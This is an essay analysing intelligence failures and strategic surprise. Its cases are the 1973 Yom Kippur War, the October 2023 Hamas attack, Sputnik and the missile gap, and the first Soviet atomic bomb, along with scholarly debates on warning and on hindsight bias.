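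Marwan met Zamir in London late on 5 October. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* translates the telegram that Zamir's aide then sent home, which put the chances of an attack on both fronts the next day at "99 percent". It described the plan to advance about 10 kilometres and stated that Egypt's new surface-to-surface missiles were not yet operational, so Sadat was going to war without meeting the conception's conditions. The Mossad already had a report that a war might develop out of a large exercise. Zamir reminded Marwan of it, and Marwan confirmed that this was now happening.

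Zamir's first message woke Meir at 3.50 a.m. The Israelis expected the attack at six in the evening, but it came four hours earlier. According to Bar-Joseph, only three of the 300 Israeli tanks in Sinai were in position at the canal. Even then, intelligence officers set aside Marwan's account of Egypt's limited aims and relied on an earlier Egyptian plan for a drive deep into Sinai. Israeli commanders therefore planned a long retreat, which Elazar delayed until it proved unnecessary.

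Historians still argue over whether Marwan was a double agent. Bar-Joseph defends him in *A Question of Loyalty*, while the journalist Ronen Bergman concluded in 2025 that Marwan was part of Egypt's deception, according to Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*. Bergman's view is hard to reconcile with the telegram, in which Marwan suggested that Israel might still prevent the war by announcing publicly that it knew the plan.

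### Did Israel's leaders see the attack coming?

Ben-Zvi disputes the usual account. He argues that Dayan had given up the conception for Syria by 26 September, when he visited the Golan and saw where the missiles were, and for Egypt by 5 October. In his view, the worst mistake was misjudging Arab capabilities. Dayan and Elazar thought the regular army and air force could hold both fronts while the reservists assembled.

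Dayan did send reinforcements to the Golan, which had roughly 180 tanks instead of 70 when the attack came. This looks more like preparation for a limited raid on Israeli settlements, which Dayan had said he feared, than for the 1,400 Syrian tanks that came. Ben-Zvi also dates Zamir's warning from London to the morning of 5 October, a day too early, which makes the leaders seem more certain than they were. The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'* published minutes from 5 October in which Elazar admitted that he lacked sufficient proof that Egypt and Syria did not intend to attack, but had no conclusive signs that they did.

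Ben-Zvi's point about capabilities still holds despite this correction. On the morning of 6 October, when hardly anyone doubted that war was coming, Dayan still argued for a limited call-up. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* likewise finds that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October, but that he and Dayan misjudged how hard it would be for that army to hold out alone.

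Elazar's deputy, General Israel Tal, recognized that the decision to call up reserves did not require certainty about war. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, he argued that an unnecessary call-up would waste money and spoil some soldiers' holidays, but that doing nothing before a real attack would bring disaster. The threshold for an alarm is set by weighing the same two errors, and by that reasoning even a low probability of war justified a call-up.

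### The officers or the system

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for Aman's failure. Aman's officers clung to the conception after it had become obsolete. Zeira had promised the army enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way, but the commission found no grounds for that promise. The officers also explained away the many warnings of the last days before the war as signs of an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria.

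The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts. It found that Dayan had no duty to order more precautions than his generals advised, and it praised Meir for mobilising the reserves on the last morning. Her government still fell after the report came out. The commission also criticised the system, in which Aman was the only body that assessed intelligence for the government, and the army was so sure of being warned that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular forces alone.

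Bar-Joseph puts more weight on individuals, above all Zeira. His main evidence concerns the listening devices in Egypt, which insiders called Israel's "insurance policy". According to Israel Hayom, Zeira's subordinates asked him repeatedly in the last week to switch them on. He refused, partly because he feared the Egyptians would find them and partly because he did not expect war. Elazar testified that he had not known they were off. When Dayan asked on 5 October whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, Zeira answered "Totally quiet". Because the devices were off, their silence was not evidence against an attack. Bar-Joseph believes that Zeira deliberately misled his superiors.

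Zeira replied that the devices ran for more than nine hours on the night of 4 October and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis says documents support Zeira. According to Kipnis, the Egyptians sent the final order on paper, so the devices could not have caught it, and Israel's leaders were wrong to count on any source to warn them. He puts more of the blame on Dayan and Meir, who expected Sadat to give diplomacy another chance. Noam Shapira, who collected signals intelligence on Egypt during the war, also doubts that the devices would have changed much, because Zeira already had enough evidence and misread it.

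Even by Zeira's account, the devices were off for most of a week in which his superiors relied on them. He told the commission that they were his safeguard in case his analysts were wrong. He could therefore have used them to test the conception, but he delayed because he believed the conception and so thought the test unnecessary. He also faced dissent within Aman, where by 5 October five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Israel's leaders did not know this.

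Others see the failure as systemic. Hacohen (2020), a retired Israeli general, argues in *The Yom Kippur War* that it could happen again despite the army's reforms. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the conception as an ordinary working assumption of the kind every intelligence service needs. This is partly fair, because analysts cannot interpret troop movements without some idea of what the enemy wants, but a working assumption is safe only if someone has decided what evidence would overturn it.

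The commission noted that Zeira had been in his post only a year and had inherited Aman's way of thinking. A more open-minded director would probably have passed on his analysts' doubts and might have gained the army a day or two. But even if such failures are avoidable, he could not have guaranteed the warning that the army's plans required. Zeira's conduct helps to explain why the mistake lasted until the final morning, but the mistake did so much damage because the army had no plan in case he was wrong.

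### Failure of imagination

A failure of imagination means not considering a possibility at all, so nobody looks for evidence of it. Schelling's warning against treating the unfamiliar as improbable helps explain this. Planners see no need to consider what seems improbable, so it stays unfamiliar.

The phrase "failure of imagination" became famous through the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2001 attacks, which concluded in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. It found that some officials had thought about terrorists using aircraft as weapons, but the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not analysed how such an attack might work or what signs would precede it.

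Before the 1973 war, Israeli leaders had considered an Egyptian and Syrian attack and judged it unlikely. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes meetings held ten months before the war. Zeira put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". Elazar raised the possibility of a simultaneous attack by both countries but thought it improbable. Meir said of war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

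Bar calls the 1973 attack a situational surprise, meaning that the threat was known but seemed improbable at the time. In a fundamental surprise, by contrast, nobody had considered the scenario possible. Which term fits depends on how precisely we describe the event. Israel's leaders had imagined war with Egypt, but Aman did not take seriously the idea that Egypt would cross the canal, stop after 10 kilometres and wait for diplomats. Zamir came closest to foreseeing this in December 1972, when he predicted a "small war" to break the diplomatic deadlock, though he expected only local harassment.

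The two errors need different remedies. Inventing scenarios and collecting information more widely can help when nobody has thought of a danger. But officials who have considered a danger and dismissed it often already have the evidence in their files. They would gain more from writing down in advance what would change their minds, and from preparing for the possibility that they are wrong.

### The test of October 2023

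After 1973 Israel tried to keep its intelligence assumptions from going unchallenged again. The Mossad and the foreign ministry gained a larger role in assessing intelligence, and Aman set up a department, which became known as the devil's advocate, to argue against its own conclusions. The department was still operating on 7 October 2023, when fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence in large numbers and took Israel by surprise.

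Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel in Israeli intelligence, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the October 2023 attack surprised Israel partly because it failed to imagine that Hamas intended a mass invasion and could carry one out. Bar disagrees and classes the surprise with that of 1973, because Israel had watched Hamas closely for years. The evidence supports Bar's view. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an invasion more than a year before the attack, and that officers had judged it beyond the group's abilities. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan, a more senior officer dismissed the warning.

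The reforms failed against the kind of error they were meant to catch. One surprise does not prove them worthless, since nobody can count the mistakes they prevented, and Bar thinks competition between agencies did improve their assessments. But several agencies can share one belief, in which case their agreement is little extra evidence for it. An office assigned to play devil's advocate will disagree whether or not an attack is coming, so a busy commander can learn very little from its dissent alone.

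## Was Sputnik a surprise, and to whom?

In 1957 the US government expected the Soviet Union to launch a satellite, but the launch still became the best-known technological shock of the Cold War. The attacks of 1941 and 1973, by contrast, surprised the people in charge. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit on 4 October. It was an aluminium ball 22 inches wide that weighed about 184 pounds and did little except transmit beeps. According to *NASA's Origins and the Dawn of the Space Age*, it passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, before Radio Moscow announced it.

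### What the White House knew

The Soviets had made their plans public. In January 1955, according to NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*, Radio Moscow told listeners to expect a satellite before long. That July the White House announced an American satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that would run from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet government soon said it would launch satellites too.

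Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, use declassified documents to trace the CIA's forecasts. In December 1955 the American intelligence services jointly judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later CIA scientists revised the date to late 1956 or early 1957, assuming an all-out Soviet effort. According to a second estimate, in March 1957, the Soviets could launch a satellite that year and would probably try hard to be first.

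Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's journal and were defending the agency, which newspapers had accused of failing. But the estimates date from before the launch, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. They are better evidence than the memories of Eisenhower's staff secretary, who said in 2000 that the president had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more.

The administration also had a warning about how people would react. The National Security Council's *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (1955), usually known as NSC 5520, set out the policy for the American satellite and predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the nation that launched first. Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, called the contest "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

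Eisenhower approved the policy but did not treat it as a race. He wanted to keep the satellite separate from the military missile programmes so that it would not delay them or expose their secrets. He also hoped that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries in space, a right that spy satellites would later need. In autumn 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which still had two stages under development, over an Army proposal that used the existing Redstone rocket. The Army had expected to be ready about a year sooner.

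The CIA could not say when the Soviets would launch a satellite. In April 1957 it learned that they were preparing to fire something, but analysts could not tell whether this would be a satellite or an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. The same rocket could do both jobs, so activity at the launch site gave little indication of which was planned. In July the CIA received a report that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague to expect the satellite launch in September or October. On 30 September, four days before Sputnik went into orbit, the CIA circulated another scientist's remark that the satellite was still being tested, which suggested a delay.

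The White House thus had good strategic warning and almost no tactical warning. An exact date would have helped officials prepare a public statement, but they could not have produced an American satellite in a few weeks. The warnings of 1954 and 1955 were more valuable because the administration could still have chosen a rocket that would be ready sooner.

### Why an expected launch caused a shock

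Six days after the launch, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the president and his advisers that it "had not come as a surprise", according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). Dulles described an estimate that the Soviets could launch a satellite any time after November 1957, which would have made Sputnik a month early. The documents that Ryan and Keeley cite give earlier dates, so Dulles or the note-taker probably got the date wrong. Eisenhower told everyone present to answer questions by saying the United States had a good plan and would stick to it.

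The public had heard a lot about the American satellite but very little about the possibility that the Soviets would launch first. Ron Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, a chapter for the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, blames much of the shock on this confident publicity and on the launches that followed. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik II, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. On 6 December the first American attempt blew up on the launch pad. The United States finally launched a satellite, the 31-pound Explorer I, on 31 January 1958. It could do so only because the Army had kept its own rocket available after Washington told the Army to stop work.

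The Soviets announced a launch only after it had succeeded, while the Americans gave out the date and time beforehand. After an American launch was postponed in early December, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles pleaded with colleagues to say nothing in future until a satellite was in orbit, according to the minutes of the National Security Council.

Most of Congress was as surprised as the public. The CIA had briefed a few senior members on the Soviet satellite, which Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, confirmed to a journalist. The agency had almost certainly not briefed William Minshall, an Ohio congressman who accused it of being "asleep at the switch".

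At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He had good grounds for saying so, because photographs from the U-2, a secret high-altitude spy plane, suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. But he could not cite the photographs without revealing the flights, and in November he rejected Allen Dulles's advice to make them public. His calm could easily look like complacency to anyone who did not know about the flights.

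Langan Riekhof and Lin count Sputnik as a strategic surprise because the supposedly backward Soviet Union launched a satellite first. They require a strategic surprise to reach policymakers. By that standard, Eisenhower does not count as the surprised party, but Congress does, because it voted the money for the response. Eisenhower had read that coming second would damage American prestige, but he misjudged the reaction and decided that the damage would be tolerable. Soviet leaders seem to have misjudged the reaction too. Lehman writes that Moscow was slow to comment on the launch and began to exploit it only when it saw the excitement in the West.

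### What the launch revealed about Soviet rockets

Even people who had expected a Soviet satellite learned something from Sputnik about Soviet rocketry. The Soviets launched it on the R-7, the rocket they had announced in August as a successful ICBM. At the time, the CIA told a congressional subcommittee that it could neither confirm nor deny the claim. Sputnik made the claim much more credible, because a rocket must reach a slightly higher speed to orbit the earth than to hit another continent. President Eisenhower understated this connection when he told reporters that the satellite and the missile were "related only indirectly" (*The President's News Conference*, 1957). Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told the National Security Council that Soviet rocketry was "even more advanced" than American officials had thought.

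But a rocket that can launch a satellite is not yet a usable weapon, because a warhead, unlike a satellite, has to survive its return through the atmosphere and land near its target. The launch also did not show how many rockets the Soviets could build or how quickly their crews could prepare one for firing. According to Lehman, the R-7 had a patchy test record, so Soviet engineers hastily assembled the light Sputnik and put off a much heavier satellite, which later flew as Sputnik III. The R-7 soon proved a poor ICBM, although versions of it launched spacecraft for decades.

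Sputnik changed the expected balance of power much more than the actual one. Christian Herter of the State Department told the National Security Council that the first foreign reactions were "pretty somber" and that even America's best allies wanted assurance that the Soviets had not overtaken the United States. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, thought that diplomats at the United Nations were already calming down as they realised that each side could still annihilate the other.

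### The atomic test of 1949

The prospect of Soviet missiles was frightening because the Soviet Union already had nuclear warheads to put on them. Langan Riekhof and Lin claim that the first Soviet bomb came at least five years early, but the memorandum they cite, dated 6 July 1948 and addressed to President Truman, does not support this. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the first date and three years and ten months before the second.

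The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, used the earlier date to defend the agency. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents, quotes him telling a congressional committee "I don't think we were taken by surprise" and putting the error at only a "few months". That was a generous reading of the memorandum, because a government that plans around the most probable date will be unprepared for a test nearly four years earlier. CIA analysts had also repeated the mid-1953 estimate in a paper produced three weeks after the test.

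The estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb had grown worse over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) finds that in the first estimate, in October 1946, analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could have one before 1953. They had become more confident with little new direct evidence. They based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had stolen information and knew that a bomb could work, advantages the Americans had lacked. They also thought the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore and that Western export restrictions on uranium and equipment were holding it back.

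An informant who was a chemical engineer supplied strong evidence against this view, reporting that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium east each month. Chemists could use the calcium to separate uranium metal from its ore. The United States produced between 3 and 5 tons of calcium a year. The shipments implied that the Soviets might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. CIA analysts had estimated Soviet uranium reserves from pre-war geological surveys, and they noticed that the estimated reserves could not support such a programme. They concluded that the programme must be going badly, rather than questioning the surveys.

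The Americans were much better at detecting the Soviet test than at forecasting it. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Burr writes that this was the detection system's 112th alert, and that earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111. The Air Force could easily check the new alert by sending up more aircraft and analysing the dust, so it did not dismiss it as another false alarm. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Soviet leaders had hoped to keep the test secret to avoid spurring the American nuclear programme, and they probably did not know that the United States could detect it.

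### The missile gap in numbers

American intelligence overestimated Soviet missiles after underestimating the Soviet bomb. The "missile gap" was the belief, widespread from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States.

The first forecast after Sputnik was fairly modest. In December 1957 *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957), a special estimate by the intelligence services, forecast that the Soviets would have up to 10 prototype missiles ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Gaither Report, which a panel of outside experts had presented to the president a month earlier, was more alarming. It grew out of studies that the National Security Council had requested in April, six months before Sputnik, to help it decide whether to build shelters for civilians. The panel went beyond shelters and urged a larger American missile force. Its secret findings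 soon reached the newspapers.

By 1960 the forecasts had risen, and the intelligence services disagreed about them. The 1960 forecasts in the table come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The bottom row shows what American intelligence estimated when the forecast dates arrived, and its first figure comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

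| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, forecast in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, forecast in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, forecast in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimate, with better evidence | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The CIA's forecast for 1961 was between 6 and 15 times too high, and even the lowest forecast was at least double the later figure. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from a bigger American missile programme, gave the highest numbers. This does not prove bad faith, since the CIA did not buy missiles and its forecast was nearly as inaccurate.

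A 1958 CIA review that Ryan and Keeley quote helps explain the error. The reviewers were proud that the agency had said the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, but admitted that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". The difference between "could" and "would" did not matter for Sputnik, because the Soviets wanted to be first and launched in the year the CIA thought they could, but it mattered a great deal for missiles. The R-7 was an awkward weapon, so the Soviets built few and worked on better designs.

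American analysts had no photographs of a large missile force, so they estimated what Soviet industry could produce and what Soviet planners might want. One *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960 described three possible Soviet programmes and calculated when each would threaten the main American cities and the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. Either of the two larger programmes would put the bases at risk by the start of 1961. This was a reasonable way to find out how vulnerable the bombers were, but politicians and officials mistook possible Soviet forces for the forces that would exist. That mistake is a standing risk of capabilities-based planning, which means preparing for what a rival could do.

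The comparison with American forces was also lopsided. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, people compared the missiles that the Soviets might acquire with those that the United States had already decided to build. The United States could have changed its plans if the Soviet projections proved right. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, a 1968 CIA talking paper, puts much of the blame for the scare on public comparisons of this kind, and maintains that the estimates contributed to it but did not cause it. The claim that they did not cause it is hard to accept in full, because the same paper concedes that the estimates "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects and that both critics and defenders of the administration used them.

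In April 1960 a working group from the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Agency found only one operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union, the test range at Tyuratam, although the official estimate projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960. But the Soviet Union was huge and American aircraft had photographed only parts of it, so failing to find missiles was weak evidence that there were none. Analysts had strong evidence against a large force only after reconnaissance satellites had covered enough territory that they would probably have seen one.

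Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, also supplied material on the programme's difficulties, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. The material had little immediate effect, partly because it differed so much from what analysts expected. In June 1961 the CIA still estimated 50 to 100 operational launchers. The estimate fell to between 10 and 25 in September, when new information gave analysts what they called a "much firmer base".

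Sputnik had made satellite reconnaissance politically easier. At the Council's meeting on 10 October 1957, Quarles observed that the Soviet satellite had flown over nearly every country and nobody had protested. The Soviets had helped establish the freedom of space that Eisenhower wanted, and the United States later used it to photograph Soviet missile sites by satellite.

### What the response achieved and what it cost

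Commentators use "Sputnik moment" to mean a shock that stirs a country into useful effort, and they later applied the phrase to DeepSeek-R1. Much of the American response to Sputnik fits that description. In 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to pursue ambitious military research, and the government created NASA to run the civilian space programme. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for training in science and engineering. Lehman reports that the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, rose by 271% in a single year.

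Eisenhower did not stick to the existing plan for long. Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* records that by 22 January 1958 he had given the highest priority to a list that included two ICBMs, anti-missile defences, scientific satellites and Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from under water. The Navy cut a submarine already under construction in two and inserted a section with missile tubes, which put Polaris on patrol in 1960, about five years sooner than a new design would have allowed.

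Lehman calls the overall response an "overwhelming success", though he thinks Washington handled the first months badly. He credits the education act with training much of the country's national-security workforce over the next four decades. He also argues that American technological success hastened the collapse of the Soviet Union, but too much happened between 1957 and 1991 for anyone to trace that collapse to Sputnik with confidence. Livermore, which published his chapter, designed the small warhead that made Polaris possible, so it is not a neutral judge of the arms programme.

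The missile gap did not exist, but the best parts of the response were worth having anyway. Scientists and engineers are useful whatever a rival is building. A submarine at sea is hard to find and destroy, so Polaris protected the American deterrent whether the Soviets had 10 missiles or 500. The growth in the number of warheads is harder to justify. Lehman gives the American stockpile as 5,543 in 1957 and 31,255 in 1967, six years after intelligence agencies had withdrawn their forecasts of a huge Soviet force. Sputnik was only one cause of that build-up, but the fear that followed it made restraint politically difficult. John F. Kennedy, for example, campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the missile gap.

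The reaction was also dangerous. The demand for information about Soviet missiles made U-2 flights more urgent, and in May 1960 the Soviets shot one down. A summit that was to discuss Berlin then collapsed. Lehman suggests that Soviet leaders, encouraged by their successes in space, may also have taken greater risks over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. Cuba is a doubtful example, because the Soviet Union was well behind in ICBMs by then and may at least as plausibly have placed shorter-range missiles there to make up for that weakness.

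Sputnik did the United States no military harm. Most of the expense and danger came from what Americans believed it meant, and a modest effort beforehand might have prevented some of that. Eisenhower admitted on 9 October 1957 that the United States could already have put a satellite in orbit with military rockets, though he thought this would have slowed the missile programme and made the satellite less useful to science. Even without changing rockets, he could have told the public in advance that the Soviets might well be first. This would have given away no secrets, because the Soviets had been saying so themselves.

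## Can better intelligence prevent surprise?

The United States built a new system of intelligence agencies after Pearl Harbor, and Israel reformed its own after the 1973 war. Al-Qaeda still surprised the United States in 2001, and Hamas surprised Israel in 2023. Richard Betts thinks that no reform can end intelligence failures. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, replies that good warning does stop attacks, and that scholars overlook this because they mostly study disasters.

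### Betts's case that failures are inevitable

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) names three obstacles to accurate warning: the evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge, and reforms decay. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) explains how these obstacles work in practice. When reports conflict, a careful analyst writes a cautious assessment, and leaders can then quote whichever parts suit their policy. Reforms take time and money, so busy officials let them lapse unless they bring some visible benefit. Both *Analysis, War, and Decision* and Betts's *Surprise Attack* blame leaders more than analysts.

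His claim is more modest than the word "inevitable" suggests. He accepted that small reforms could make failures rarer and argued only that some would always happen. One prevented attack therefore doesn't refute him. His theory also doesn't excuse any particular mistake, such as leaving Israel's listening devices switched off in 1973.

Betts found some evidence in the 1973 war that reorganizing intelligence may not prevent surprise. He listed six reforms under discussion for Israel, including more independence for civilian intelligence and a central office for estimates, and matched each with an American equivalent. American agencies had still missed the war. On the day it began, the CIA judged in a bulletin that an attack "makes little sense" for Egypt (Marchio 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*). The comparison is weaker because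 the Americans relied heavily on Israeli estimates.

A reform that corrects one error can encourage its opposite. In 1973 officials trusted finished assessments and disregarded raw reports of Egyptian preparations. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, Betts notes, American leaders focused instead on the latest raw reports, which contributed to another failure. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) cites another example from one of Betts's later books. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, overseers wanted fewer people to see reports on secret operations, but after the attacks of 2001 the main recommendation was to share information more widely.

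In worst-case analysis, one of the reforms that Betts examined, analysts assume the most dangerous explanation of what they see. This would have helped Israel in 1973. But if analysts treat every threat as serious, leaders cannot tell which ones deserve action. In effect, the method lowers the threshold for an alarm, so it catches more attacks but also causes alert fatigue.

Devil's advocacy looks easier, since it only requires someone to argue against the prevailing view. Marchio describes how William Colby, the CIA's director, tried to introduce it three weeks after the 1973 war began. Colby's staff took until November 1974 to produce a proposal, and most of the managers they interviewed disliked the idea. Some said that an advocate known to be playing a role would drift towards extreme positions. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissent that the agencies did not believe.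 The managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to change anything, and Colby's initiative never led to a decision.

These objections show why the trade-off is hard to escape. Leaders can ignore a devil's advocate who they think is only playing a role. If they take the advocate seriously, they gain a respectable argument for whatever they already wanted to do, even when the prevailing view is correct. A former head of CIA analysis suggested reserving the method for cases in which the minority view, if right, would have very serious consequences. That would limit the confusion to a few judgements.

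### Handel's paradoxes and Wirtz's theory

Michael Handel pointed out that a successful warning can look like a false alarm. If an agency predicts an attack and the government mobilises, the enemy may notice and call the attack off. The historian Avi Shlaim, quoted by Betts, wrote that the agency's success "would have been expressed in the falsification of its predictions". Betts adds, on Handel's information, that General Elazar lost credibility after the uneventful alert of May 1973. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October he failed to persuade his colleagues.

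Analysts can also use the paradox to excuse any failed prediction. To tell a deterred attack from an imaginary one, a historian needs evidence that the enemy had prepared and then stood down, which usually means waiting for the enemy's records.

Wirtz starts from Handel's other paradox, that a risky plan becomes safer because the victim does not expect it, and asks why weaker parties seek surprise. In an ordinary battle, each side tries to wreck the other's plans. Surprise briefly removes that opposition, so the attacker's main problem becomes logistics, such as how fast a column can drive down an undefended road. A strong state can win by wearing its enemy down, so surprise is most tempting to a weak one. The advantage ends when the victim starts to react. On 11 September 2001, passengers on the fourth hijacked aircraft learned by telephone what was happening and stopped the hijackers from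 completing their mission.

Wirtz criticises Handel for never explaining how the victim contributes to the surprise. A victim that dismisses a plan as reckless may be right that it would fail and still be surprised, because the weaker side can wrongly expect it to work. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, when communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam, most American analysts dismissed reports that the communists planned to start a popular uprising. They correctly believed that the population would not rebel, but the communists attacked anyway. Analysts therefore need to ask both what would work and what the enemy thinks will work.

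Historians remember the few reckless plans that succeeded, but most are abandoned or fail, so such plans are rightly considered unlikely. Handel's statement that "the greater the risk, the smaller it becomes" is therefore not literally true.

### Dahl's case for precise warning

Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compared intelligence failures with successes. The successes include the Battle of Midway and a 1993 case in which the FBI, with the help of an informant inside the group, broke up a plot to bomb landmarks in New York. Dahl concluded that governments prevented attacks when they had precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it, and that imagination and better analysis did not make the difference.

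This seriously challenges the idea that warnings are usually lost among irrelevant information. A leader who learns of a target, a method and a group of suspects can send the police, but has no obvious order to give after hearing only that terrorists may strike somewhere this year. On Dahl's account, better intelligence collection can therefore overcome some of the disbelief that Betts treats as a permanent feature of human psychology.

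The two agree on more than their titles suggest. The American Interest (2007) quotes Betts as also writing that the best intelligence is useless if those in authority do not use it. They differ over how far a government can improve its chances of avoiding surprise.

Dahl's remedy suits terrorist plots better than wars. Police can plant an informant and arrest a few people, and a mistaken arrest does far less harm than a mistaken mobilisation. In 1973 Israel's leaders acted on a precise warning from an excellent source, but it came only ten hours before the attack. Historians also risk circular reasoning if they call leaders receptive because they acted, then use that receptiveness to explain why they acted. The evidence of receptiveness has to come from before the decision, for instance from what leaders had already said about the threat or spent on countering it.

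### What studies of failure leave out

According to an old saying repeated in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, "Every event is an operational success or an intelligence failure." Failures lead to inquiries and open archives, while successes often stay secret. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani 2025) finds that most of the literature consists of studies of single failures, with a few exceptions such as Dahl's work. Such studies can show how a warning went wrong, but not which signals or habits separate failure from success.

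A historian who studies only surprise attacks cannot tell whether superiors were wrong to overrule analysts' warnings, because that also depends on how often analysts gave similar warnings in crises that ended quietly. Suppose that superiors overruled a clear warning before 18 of 20 surprise attacks, and that they also overruled equally clear warnings in 180 of 200 crises that ended quietly. The warnings then preceded 90% of both the attacks and the quiet endings, so their likelihood ratio was 1 and superiors lost nothing by ignoring them. If analysts had given such warnings in only 10 of the quiet crises, the ratio would have been 18, and ignoring them would have been a grave mistake.

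Researchers need to compare attacks with crises that ended quietly to learn which signals are informative, and surprise attacks with prevented ones to learn what governments must do once they have a signal. Dahl makes the second comparison, as Levite did on a smaller scale with Pearl Harbor and Midway. Neither study shows how often equally precise reports turned out to be wrong.

Counting correct forecasts does not solve the problem either. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950 and rejected every prediction of war: "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." He missed both world wars, yet if he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time.

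### The hindsight experiments

Historians who study a surprise know how it ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of this knowledge in experiments. He later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that the experiments owed much to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. The others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Fischhoff gave different groups different outcomes, so most of these students read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

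He ran the experiment six times with four events, which produced 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who believed that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimated chance of a British victory was 34% without an ending and 57% after a report that the British had won. On average, reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students assigned to it. The effect was greater for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is troubling for the study of strategic surprise because nearly all its cases involve such outcomes.

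The ending also affected which facts the students thought mattered. They rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" got an average of 5.8 from students who believed that the British had won, 4.3 from those who had read no ending, and 4.1 from those who believed the Gurkas had won. In Wohlstetter's terms, believing that the British had won made a piece of noise look like a signal.

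Fischhoff then tested whether people could undo the effect. He told 80 students the supposed outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students guessed how people who did not know the outcome would answer, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. In a related study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When asked later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

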